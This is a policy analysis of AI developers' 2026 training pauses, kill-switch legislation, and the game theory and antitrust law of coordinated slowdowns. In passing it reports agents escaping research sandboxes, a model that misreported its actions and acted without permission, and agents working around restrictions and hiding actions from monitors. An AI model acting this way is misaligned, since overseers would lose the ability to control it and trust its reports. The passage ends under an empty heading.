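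OpenAI first stopped only the affected run. It later extended the pause to all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models, until it had confirmed the repair and tested its defences again by attacking them, according to the incident report quoted in *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026). The company also abandoned the model involved and planned to train a new one with better alignment. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that OpenAI announced the wider pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that it was reviewing what its agents had done on US government websites over the summer. OpenAI expected to have to "hit pause" again.

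OpenAI resumed work on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* uses OpenAI's count of 11 days, which starts from the pause of the affected run on 20 September. If the wider pause began when OpenAI announced it, it lasted about six days. OpenAI did not disclose that it had resumed until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A competitor that had slowed down because OpenAI was pausing would have relied on outdated information for three weeks.

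To decide whether it could resume, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. They succeeded in several ways. The company then repaired the flaws they had used, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and barred internet access during training. It reported finding no route to the internet that agents could easily use while evading its monitoring. The exercise also uncovered a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, whose maintainers then released corrected versions.

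These tests needed agents that could use tools. OpenAI had stopped tool use, among other activities, for its most capable models, so it must have made an exception or used weaker models. A pause on all tool-using agents would have prevented the tests that justified ending the pause, and the flaw in Brotli might have gone unnoticed for longer.

OpenAI's grounds for resuming were mostly its own test results. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research disclosed that an earlier pilot review had found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes.

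OpenAI's stop to all tool use by its most capable models probably did not affect customers, or defenders working with released models. Taken literally, the stop could have included customers' use of GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI described what resumed on 1 October as training and "internal inference", meaning its own use of the models.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

While the September pause was still in force, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (28 September). In tests, the model deceived more than its predecessor, for instance by misreporting what it had or had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe. This was a different model from the one that had reached the internet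 on 20 September.

Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become better at finishing difficult tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it is hard to make an agent persistent and keep it within its limits. OpenAI stopped only the release. It kept refining the underlying model and looking for the cause of the problem, work that a stop to training would have blocked.

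### Anthropic's stops after its own incidents

Anthropic had also paused some work over the summer. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that the company disclosed around the start of September that it had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents in late July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute, and kept assuming that it was in a simulation even after finding evidence that it was on the live internet. *Axios* (2026), a summary of the American outlet's coverage by the Azerbaijani news agency Report, describes a narrower pause that covered some cyber tests and certain high-risk training environments. Most of the training resumed after Anthropic improved monitoring and isolation.

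Anthropic built a system that blocks apparent escape attempts and ends the task. It also cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. It had already moved about 150 product engineers to security since April.

The public had little chance to follow this pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reported that in mid-August Anthropic still maintained that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. That position may be consistent with a pause limited to certain training environments, but outsiders could easily have thought that only OpenAI was slowing down.

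Another stop followed in October 2026, when Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, although it called the impact of the incidents involved minimal. It reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The suspension protects outsiders, but tests without live internet access may reveal less about how a model will behave online.

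### Anthropic's measures of November

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next generation of models from November to January, to protect the models' weights better and improve their alignment (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). No incident prompted the delay. Anthropic will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January. It is moving more than 100 technical staff, including several of its most senior leaders in capability research, to alignment, security and safeguards, in addition to the dozens who had moved in the preceding months. It has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

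Anthropic is also delaying the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers are better at catching misuse, which has pushed back some launches. The delay does not apply to models already on the market. Anthropic can still give selected partners early access, but defenders outside that group have to wait for the general release.

The 14-day waiting period is the narrowest of the measures because it bars only capability research with the new model. Safety work and most emergency uses are still allowed, as they would be under the longer wait that Amodei wants written into law.

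### How much time the delays gain

Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks could use up a large part of a company's lead. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that Amodei presents the delay as a precaution, taken without any credible concern about a security incident. Amodei's comparison measures the delay's effect on Anthropic's competitive position, not its effect on safety. Anthropic has not published a test that would show whether six weeks are enough to secure the weights and improve alignment.

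The mathematician Olle Häggström finds Anthropic's 14-day waiting period absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude will pass before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI, and that nothing advances during each wait. The waits would then gain 84 days in total. He thinks six generations may well be too many, so the gain could be smaller. It would shrink further if Anthropic used its older models for capability research during each wait, which its promise allows.

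By the same arithmetic, the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants the law to require would gain 360 to 540 days. Häggström's deeper complaint is that Amodei will not adopt the longer wait unless competitors must do the same. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its rivals do. Amodei calls the 14-day wait a small first step that Anthropic may lengthen.

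Häggström is right that 14 days is a trivial delay, but the wait makes more sense as time for inspection. In September OpenAI took 11 days to close a gap in its network, test its defences and resume, so two weeks may be enough to find and repair a fault of that size. Two weeks is unlikely to be enough to determine whether a new model is aligned, and the wait ends on schedule whatever the inspection finds. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in August that pacing should mean "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, not a fixed delay. Anthropic's pretraining delay, which the company can extend, comes closer to what she described than its waiting period does.

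### Stopping to contain a fault and stopping in advance

Some of these stops were themselves the response to an incident. Others were precautions, taken before any harm had occurred.

| Stop | Prompted by | Purpose | Length or condition for ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, tool use in research clusters (July) | Attack on Hugging Face | Containment | Until each project met new controls |
| OpenAI, reinforcement learning (August) | The attack and Astra's test results | Both | Two weeks; largest run resumed on 28 August |
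| Anthropic, some training (summer) | Two incidents | Containment | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, most capable models (September) | A model reached the internet | Containment | 11 days, by OpenAI's count |
| OpenAI, release of GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Poor results in alignment tests | Precaution | OpenAI cancelled the release |
| Anthropic, live internet in evaluations (October) | Unintended actions on real websites | Containment | Open-ended |
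| Anthropic, pretraining (November) | No incident | Precaution | At least six weeks |
| Anthropic, general release (by November) | Weak misuse classifiers | Precaution | Until the classifiers improve |
| Anthropic, waiting period (from November) | No incident | Precaution | 14 days for each new frontier model |

In a containment pause, stopping the faulty system is part of the response to the incident, so the two do not compete. The main danger is that the stop comes too late, as it did in September. The company needs working shutdown systems and people with the authority to stop a run at once. It must also continue diagnosis and repair. After July, for example, OpenAI ran new tests to learn why the agents had attacked, and found that they were over 100 times less likely to compromise its infrastructure under the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses.

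Precautionary pauses last longer and aren't meant to fix a particular fault, so an unrelated emergency may well arise during one. The company then needs a quick way to make exceptions. OpenAI and Anthropic could make them freely in 2026 because each had set its own limits. In Nolan's article, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, pointed out the drawback of this freedom. He called the summer's pauses a good first step but wanted pacing to be predictable and verifiable across the industry, instead of a series of ad hoc decisions.

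### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

In both July and September, the developer alone decided when to stop. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would give the federal government that power in serious cases. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack. The sponsors argue in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) that no law requires developers to be able to intervene when a powerful model misbehaves. They add that the Commerce Department had to rely awkwardly on an export law to shut down two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because of their hacking abilities.

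The bill applies to companies that offer a covered AI system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A system is covered if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million. The Department of Homeland Security would require these companies to:

- remain able to stop a model from running, cut off all users or particular accounts, and shut the system down;
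- report a covered incident within 15 days of learning of it.

When writing the rules, the department would have to consider milder measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one capability or switching customers to an earlier version. It would also have to consider the risk of a shutdown disrupting critical infrastructure. The bill does not exempt defenders who depend on the model.

If the department found that a covered incident had occurred, it could order the company to take proportionate action, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, which investigators need to diagnose what happened, and notify users where practicable. It could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours and go to court within 60 days, but asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order. Disobeying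 an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day. The bill sets no expiry date for orders.

Covered incidents include interference with a shutdown, hiding from monitoring, loss of control, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. They count only if they happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The attack on Hugging Face grew out of a structured test, so OpenAI could have argued that the law did not apply. The government could have answered that the test ended when the agents left their environment. The draft is dated 13 July, before OpenAI had traced the attack to its own models, which may explain why its terms fit the attack poorly.

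The September case would fit better, because that model was being trained, not tested. But the bill requires only the ability to stop a model and sets no time limit for doing so without an order, so a company that needed two and a half hours might still comply. It also lists stopping a model from running but not stopping a training run, although a general power to shut the system down might cover this. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* raises a more basic problem, which is that capable models can resist being switched off, for instance by copying themselves elsewhere or disabling the switch. A legal duty to maintain a switch would then help little unless the developer regularly tested it on the models it is meant to stop.

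## Is it better to slow down alone or only together with rivals?

Every stop in 2026 was unilateral. A company that acts alone can slow down immediately, but its rivals keep going. If it waits for them, the whole field may slow down, or nobody may.

### The case for acting alone

A company that limits itself does not have to negotiate, admit inspectors or wait for a new law. It can start today and lift the limit within an hour in an emergency. It also avoids the main antitrust problem, because the relevant law covers agreements between competitors. David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, made this case to Amodei and Altman in September. WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) quotes him as telling them to "go ahead" and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". Sacks also doubted that their motives were purely altruistic,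 since a company whose product enables a serious cyberattack could face enormous damages claims.

A leader that slows down may set an example, and it may also slow its imitators. *America First*, a Substack post, claims that Chinese developers make much of their progress by training on the output of public American models, a technique called distillation. If that is true, slower American progress would leave them less to copy, and the United States could slow the whole field without a treaty. *America First* calls this speculation and notes that Chinese laboratories have also invented techniques that American ones now use. The argument applies only to capabilities that outsiders can access. A slower release schedule would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the model mainly responsible was unreleased.

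The main drawback of slowing down alone is falling behind, which may leave the least careful developer in the lead, as Anthropic argued when it dropped its 2023 promise. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a simplified race in which players chose each round between a safe move and an unsafe one that took them 50% farther. The game lasted nine rounds on average and had a large final prize. Falling behind led players to take more risks. This suggests that a leader that slows down may reduce the pressure on its rivals to take risks, but if it pauses long enough to lose its lead, it comes under that pressure itself.

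### The case for acting together

A pause by one company can delay a dangerous capability by no more than that company's lead. If the runner-up is two months behind, a year's pause by the leader delays the capability by only two months. A pause by all the leading developers can delay it for as long as the pause lasts. It also preserves their relative positions, which is why Amodei believes coordination could gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

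A joint pause is much harder to set up than a unilateral one. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, reports that Anthropic's conditions would require well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same terms and verify that the others had stopped. The laboratories would also have to settle what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who decides. Arms control treaties have solved parts of the verification problem, but for objects that are easier to count than training runs. A common limit would also bind any participant that suddenly needs to act fast.

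### Two small games

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, even though both would gain from cooperating. Suppose two developers each choose whether to pause or race. The numbers below are the payoffs for one developer, and the other faces the same payoffs.

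| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 1 |

A developer gets 4 points by racing and 3 by pausing if its rival pauses, and 1 by racing and 0 by pausing if its rival races. Racing is better by one point in either case, so both race and get 1 each, although both would get 3 if they paused. A developer that is certain its rival will pause has just as much reason to race, so trust does not help. Only a change in the payoffs would help, such as a fine of more than one point for racing.

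Now suppose that both developers fear a catastrophe enough to lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 2.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

The best choice now depends on the chance *q* that the rival pauses. On average, pausing gives 3*q* and racing gives 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*, so pausing is better when *q* is greater than one half. At a 60% chance, pausing gives 1.8 and racing 1.6, while at 40% pausing gives 1.2 and racing 1.4.

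In this second game, inspectors and credible announcements can be enough to produce a pause, because each side wants to pause if the other does. But both sides have to see the game this way. A developer that thinks the danger is exaggerated is still playing the first game, and will race whatever its rival promises.

### When a country gains by pausing

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to two countries that could build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost all economically relevant mental work. Most of its seven authors work at the university KU Leuven, and two are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium.

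The model has four parameters. The capability gap (Δ) is the leader's head start. The winner's advantage (*W*) ranges from 0 (the loser shares fully in the benefits) to 1 (the winner takes all). The loss from an uncontrolled superintelligence (*C*) falls on both countries and is measured relative to the value of winning safely, so *C* = 3 means a loss three times that value. Technological uncertainty (σ) reflects how unsure the countries are that anyone can build such a system.

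A country that pauses avoids catastrophe if it wins. A country that races and wins has a safety level *s* of 0.85, which leaves a 15% chance of catastrophe. The authors derive this figure from expert surveys, whose results run from a median of about 5% for human extinction to 31% for bad or extremely bad outcomes. Each country's expected payoff is

P(win) × [*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*] + P(lose) × [*s′*(1 − *W*) − (1 − *s′*)*C*]

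where *s* is its own safety level and *s′* is its rival's. The model has four possible outcomes:

- **Safe Harmony:** both countries pause.
- **Preemption:** both race, because each fears losing more than it fears catastrophe. This is most likely when they are nearly level.
- **Trust:** each would pause if it were sure of the other, as in the second game.
- **Subversion:** the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

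The formulas in the paper's appendix give the value of *C* above which a country prefers to pause. In the unequal contest below, the leader has an 88% chance of winning if both countries make the same choice (Δ = 0.2).

| Contest | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Equal countries, winner takes all, little uncertainty (*W* = 1, σ = 0.1) | Above 1.6 | Above 8.9 |
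| The same, more uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | Above 0.8 | Above 2.2 |
| The same as the first, smaller winner's advantage (*W* = 0.7) | Above 0.8 | Above 5.9 |
| Unequal countries (*W* = 1, σ = 0.1): leader | At any cost | Above 1.4 |
| Unequal countries (*W* = 1, σ = 0.1): laggard | Above 3.6 | Above 16.4 |

In the unequal contest, a cost between 1.4 and 3.6 leads to Subversion. Above 3.6, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard then prefers to pause too. The leader's example works above 3.6 only because the laggard also fears a catastrophe.

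In The New Indian Express, Aditya Sinha uses the model to criticise Amodei. He argues that Amodei's plan assumes China will not stop and relies on export controls to keep it behind. The formulas support part of this criticism. A wider gap makes it safer for the leader to pause but raises the laggard's threshold, from 1.6 between equals to 3.6 here. Export controls could therefore make China less willing to join a pause. Anthropic has also argued, in a paper on AI leadership in 2028, that democracies must stay ahead, which gives China little reason to see a joint slowdown as neutral.

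The model leaves out a good deal, including repeated choices and intermediate speeds. Two countries that both "pause" continue to compete until one of them wins safely, so the word means something closer to a slowdown. The paper argues that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because concern about AI has risen since 2023. Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI, wins" points the other way because, as Sinha observes, it amounts to setting *W* at its maximum, which leaves the least room for an agreement.

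Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study firms that can change speed at any time. Two profit-seeking firms choose a speed between 0 and 1, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g* in between. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. If that risk is a constant λ per year, both firms earn at least as much by keeping pace with safety as by racing when

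λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β)

Here α − β is the rate at which each firm's profits grow when both race, so the right-hand side is the growth they give up by pacing. If racing raises profits by 20% a year and safety advances at half the maximum speed, pacing lowers profit growth by ten percentage points. Pacing is then worthwhile once the risk of disaster from racing reaches about 10% a year.

Self-interested firms race when the risk is low, and only pacing is stable when it is high. In between, either can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other. A firm may also gain by pausing alone. A leader can build a certain lead, then pause until safety or its rival catches up, and a firm that pauses can rely to some extent on its rival wanting to avoid disaster. Secrecy makes pacing harder, because a firm that hides its progress can build a larger lead before the other responds. Capabilities that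 are already ahead of safety remain dangerous during a pause until safety catches up, so firms still need to be able to respond to incidents in the meantime.

### How much of a lead a delay uses up

Anthropic's six-week delay equals about 23% of a six-month lead and 12% of a twelve-month one. The same calculation for other delays and leads gives:

| Delay | 3-month lead | 4-month lead | 6-month lead | 7-month lead | 12-month lead |
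|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 15% | 12% | 8% | 7% | 4% |
| 6 weeks | 46% | 35% | 23% | 20% | 12% |
| 60 days | 66% | 49% | 33% | 28% | 16% |
| 90 days | 99% | 74% | 49% | 42% | 25% |

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and that the gap had ranged from 4 to 14 months. It also found that the most capable open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reported that the US government's testing centre put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, about eight months behind the leading American models.

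Other American companies would gain first from a delay by Anthropic, because they are level with it or closest behind. If OpenAI keeps going at full speed, the American lead over China hardly shrinks. The warning that a pause helps China is therefore weak when one American company pauses and much stronger when all of them do. Amodei's proposed legally required wait of 60 to 90 days would equal 28 to 42% of a seven-month lead, and it would recur with each much more capable model. The exemption for safety work would not reduce that loss much, because the wait would still stop the work that extends the lead.

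These percentages assume that the company makes no progress during the delay and that its rival continues at the same speed. Anthropic delayed only pretraining, so it probably lost less than six weeks. The published gaps are also uncertain predictors of how long a rival will take to catch up. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes how long ago the leader was at the laggard's current level from how long the laggard will take to reach the leader's current level. Most estimates measure the first, but a pausing company needs to know the second, which depends on chips, talent and how much AI speeds up research.

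### The antitrust problem

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing benefits to competition against harms. But some kinds, including agreements to limit output, are illegal per se, meaning that courts condemn them without hearing any justification. A joint promise not to develop or release models looks much like an agreement to limit output.

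Courts may not accept safety as a defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards AI developers because AI's dangers could be catastrophic and fall on outsiders, but a company's lawyers would have to plan for years of litigation and triple damages.

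The stronger the commitment, the greater the risk. Felstead shows this with a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer pauses if its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers with similar models then pause too.

| Arrangement | Antitrust risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself | Low | There is no agreement |
| Each company hires the same auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | Medium | One company's failed test can stop another's work |
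| The companies agree to pause together | High | A court may see an illegal limit on output |
| A statute requires the pause | Very low | Obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

The features that make a pause reliable, such as notification, verification and penalties, also prove that an agreement exists. The agreement's wording matters too. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* contrasts a promise to slow down collectively with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The second promise is much easier to defend, but it does not guarantee that anyone will slow down.

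Antitrust law obstructs a joint pause much more than it obstructs sharing warnings about incidents or responding jointly to an attack. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cites a 2014 policy statement by the two federal antitrust enforcers, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), that properly designed sharing of technical information on cyber threats was unlikely to break the law. Companies could probably share details of model flaws and defences in the same way, as long as they left out release dates and training plans.

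AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson replied that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any laboratory with a concrete concern.

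Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption but wanted guidance, such as a business review letter stating whether the Justice Department would challenge a specific plan. Guidance is now scarce. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and in 2026 they were still asking what should replace those guidelines (*Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission Seek Public Comment*). New guidance would reassure companies about federal enforcers, but it would not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. A statute would solve the problem more completely, though Felstead considers it the least likely solution in the near term.

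### The political objections

The most common objection to slowing down is competition from China. AP's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* reports that Trump did not want to give up the American lead and blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, rejected a moratorium because "China will overlap us". Both were responding to calls for a slowdown that included coordination with China, but their objection applies only if China does not slow down too.

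Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, parodied this habit in *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an imaginary dialogue in which one speaker keeps proposing a mutual pause with inspections and the other keeps attacking a unilateral one. He shows that the campaign group Pause AI wants a treaty that includes China, and that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of a pause, does not want any country to stop alone. Alexander is right about proposals for countries. His point applies less clearly to companies, since Häggström wants Anthropic to accept a longer wait whatever its rivals do. Amodei's plan also gives the objection to a unilateral pause some basis, because companies in democratic countries could agree to slow down before China had agreed to anything.

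In an earlier essay, *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Alexander estimates that America has about ten times China's computing power, which gives it a lead of one to two years. He estimates that existing safety bills add about 1% to the cost of training and that likely future rules might add another 1%, which would reduce the advantage from tenfold to about 9.8-fold. Selling advanced chips to China could reduce it to about twofold. This is a good answer to people who oppose testing and disclosure rules while supporting chip exports. It has little bearing on a deliberate slowdown, which would delay progress by months rather than add a small percentage to the budget.

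In questions reproduced in *A bilateral AI pause?*, the policy analyst Dean Ball asks what the United States and China would have to achieve before they could end a joint pause, who would decide, and what would happen if they disagreed. He also asks whether they would have to stop investors from funding data centres in third countries and revoke researchers' passports, measures typical of autocracies. If so, he suggests, nearly every country able to host large data centres would have to join.

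Alexander answers the first group of questions by proposing advance agreement on a red line that starts the pause and on the safeguards that would end it, with data centres monitored while people go on using existing models. This leaves open who would settle a dispute. Ball's questions about money and people are hardest to answer for a long, complete stop. A slowdown of a few months gives researchers less reason to emigrate, and investors could not easily build a rival centre in that time. In *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, an informal online discussion, a contributor to the AI group Anima Labs raises a similar worry, expecting secret training to undermine any ban within three to four years because AI, unlike a nuclear weapon, is useful even when its owner hides it.

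Other critics object that a mutual slowdown would favor whoever is ahead, because it preserves relative positions. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and questions whether the industry should regulate itself. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that only large, established companies could afford to comply with the rules. China's Global Times, quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, made the same complaint about countries, accusing Amodei of trying to preserve an American monopoly.

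Limits that apply only above a high level of capability would not affect most newcomers, and a government is better placed than the leading companies to set them. Sinha also doubts that Anthropic controls its regulators, since the Pentagon blacklisted the company in March. But the critics have identified a real obstacle, because a laggard that accepts a common limit also agrees to stay behind. It will want something in return, such as access to safety research or chips.

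Sacks's point about liability suggests that limits may be unnecessary, because companies would slow down for their own sake if they had to pay for the harm their models cause. Sinha agrees that liability is the right tool, because the agents attacked a third party and customers' choices would not reflect that harm. However, courts award damages only after the harm is done, and no company could pay for a catastrophe.

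### Conditional commitments as a middle course

A company that promises to pause if its rivals do avoids pausing alone, the worst outcome in both games. If both sides make this promise and can check on each other, neither can race alone for long, so they must either both pause and get 3 each or both race and get 1 each.

How quickly the companies can detect cheating matters most in the first game. Suppose that payoffs accrue every week and that the honest company resumes racing when it discovers the cheating. Compared with pausing honestly, the cheat gains one point a week until discovery and loses two points a week afterwards. A company that cheats from the start is therefore better off if discovery takes more than two thirds of the planned pause, or four weeks of a six-week pause. When OpenAI resumed training in October, outsiders learned of it only after three weeks. Cheating shortly before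 a fixed end date always benefits the cheat, because discovery comes too late. This is a reason to end a pause when safety conditions are met instead of on a set day. In the second game, nobody gains by cheating while a rival is pausing, so checks mainly provide reassurance.

Such promises are weak because each developer can wait for the others to act first. As Sinha notes, none of the chief executives who endorsed Amodei's plan in September named a rate of progress, so their support required nothing of them. The promises also depend on trusted inspectors. Sinha contrasts bank examiners, whom the regulator employs, with evaluators whom an AI company invites and can partly censor. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator, a payment that makes it harder for rivals to rely on the findings. A court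 could also treat matching promises as an agreement.

A conditional commitment is still better than waiting for a treaty, provided that it specifies the trigger, the inspector and the condition for resuming. It works best alongside unilateral steps. A company that leads by several months can accept a two-week inspection or a short delay and still be ahead, even if no rival follows. But a pause long enough to use up that lead gains little extra time unless the runner-up joins. The commitment need not slow a company's response to an emergency if each company can lift its own limit after telling the others.

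## How could a shared pause delay the response to an emergency?

Under a shared pause, a developer that needs to retrain a model in an emergency may first need the agreement of an auditor, a regulator or its rivals. Two published designs are detailed enough to show what would stop and who could restart it. *Coordinated pausing* (2023), by Alaga and Schuett, proposes a pause for companies that begins when a model fails a safety test. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contains a draft treaty for states, which could last for decades. MIRI campaigns against building superintelligence.

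### Coordinated pausing among companies

Alaga and Schuett's scheme has five steps.

| Step | What stops | What goes on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Testing | Nothing | Tests of frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding flaws in software |
| 2. Individual pause | Training and fine-tuning of the model that failed; development and release of similar models; publication of related research; some access to similar models already in service | Work on models that are not similar |
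| 3. Coordinated pause | The same work on similar models at other companies | Work on models that are not similar |
| 4. Investigation | Nothing further | Isolating the model, finding out why it failed, retraining it to be safer, adding controls |
| 5. Restart | Nothing | Paused work, once the model meets a safety threshold |

The scheme has no exception for emergencies, and two of its rules could obstruct a response. Step 2 requires a developer to stop fine-tuning the failed model, but step 4 allows fine-tuning to make it safer. Repair is presumably allowed, but the scheme does not specify who decides whether a training run counts as repair.

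The restriction on models already in service could do more harm. If an unreleased model at one company failed a test of its hacking skills, other companies would have to restrict access to their own similar models, which are likely to be the ones that defenders use to find and fix flaws. A hospital's security team could lose its best tool because of a test at a company it has never dealt with. Alaga and Schuett do not define "similar", so it is hard to tell how many models this rule would affect. But they want a high threshold for failing the tests, which would make pauses rare.

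They describe four versions of the scheme, which differ in who decides when work can restart:

- **Voluntary pausing:** each developer decides for itself, under public pressure.
- **Pausing agreement:** the developers sign a contract and decide together, and independent arbitrators settle disputes.
- **Mutual auditor:** one auditor tests every company's models, and nobody restarts without its permission.
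- **Legal requirement:** a regulator decides, on the auditor's advice.

Only the voluntary version lets a company act immediately. Alaga and Schuett like its flexibility but would prefer any of the others, because nobody can enforce a voluntary pause. Under the contract version, a developer could respond to an emergency by breaking the contract and paying the penalty. They regard this as a weakness and suggest tying penalties to revenue so that breaking the contract becomes prohibitively expensive. They also suggest making the threshold for restarting stricter than the one for stopping, with more varied tests, which would make a restart take longer to approve than the pause took to begin.

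### A treaty that limits training and research

Scher and colleagues base their limits on the size of a training run, which they measure in floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps that chips perform.

| Size of run | Rule | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | Free | Nobody |
| 10²² to 10²⁴, or to 10²³ when retraining a model older than the treaty | The developer reports all code and data in advance and uses only listed techniques | American and Chinese inspectors, in writing and on site |
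| Above these limits | Banned | The treaty's technical body can make exceptions, which the United States or China can veto |

The upper limit is low, given that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the best of mid-2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could keep using existing models of any size. The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods and more efficient chips, but not applied work such as drug discovery. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would govern by consensus, and a Director-General would run the technical body.

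This draft, unlike the scheme for companies, does provide for emergencies:

- The Director-General can change the training limits and the boundaries of restricted research at once if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. The draft does not require such changes to be stricter, so the Director-General could also loosen a limit, but either country could veto this.
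- The technical body can exempt safety evaluations and other activities that the Director-General considers safe.
- Moving AI chips normally requires 14 days' notice and approval. In an emergency, a country can move them first and report it as soon as practicable.
- A country that finds someone building superintelligence should normally try sanctions before it uses sabotage or military force. In an emergency it can skip the sanctions.

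Only the rule for moving chips is a notice rule. The others depend on an official's decision or deal with punishing violators, and none clearly covers a company that must immediately retrain a large model because of a cyberattack. A country also could not leave the treaty in time, because it would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its larger clusters of AI chips.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose building limits on computation into chips and tying the chips' use to licences. An expert panel would revise the limits regularly, and regulators would have the power to revise them quickly. A company that needed to exceed a limit in an emergency would still have to wait for a new licence, whereas it could break a purely legal limit and answer for it later.

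### How a pause could harm the response

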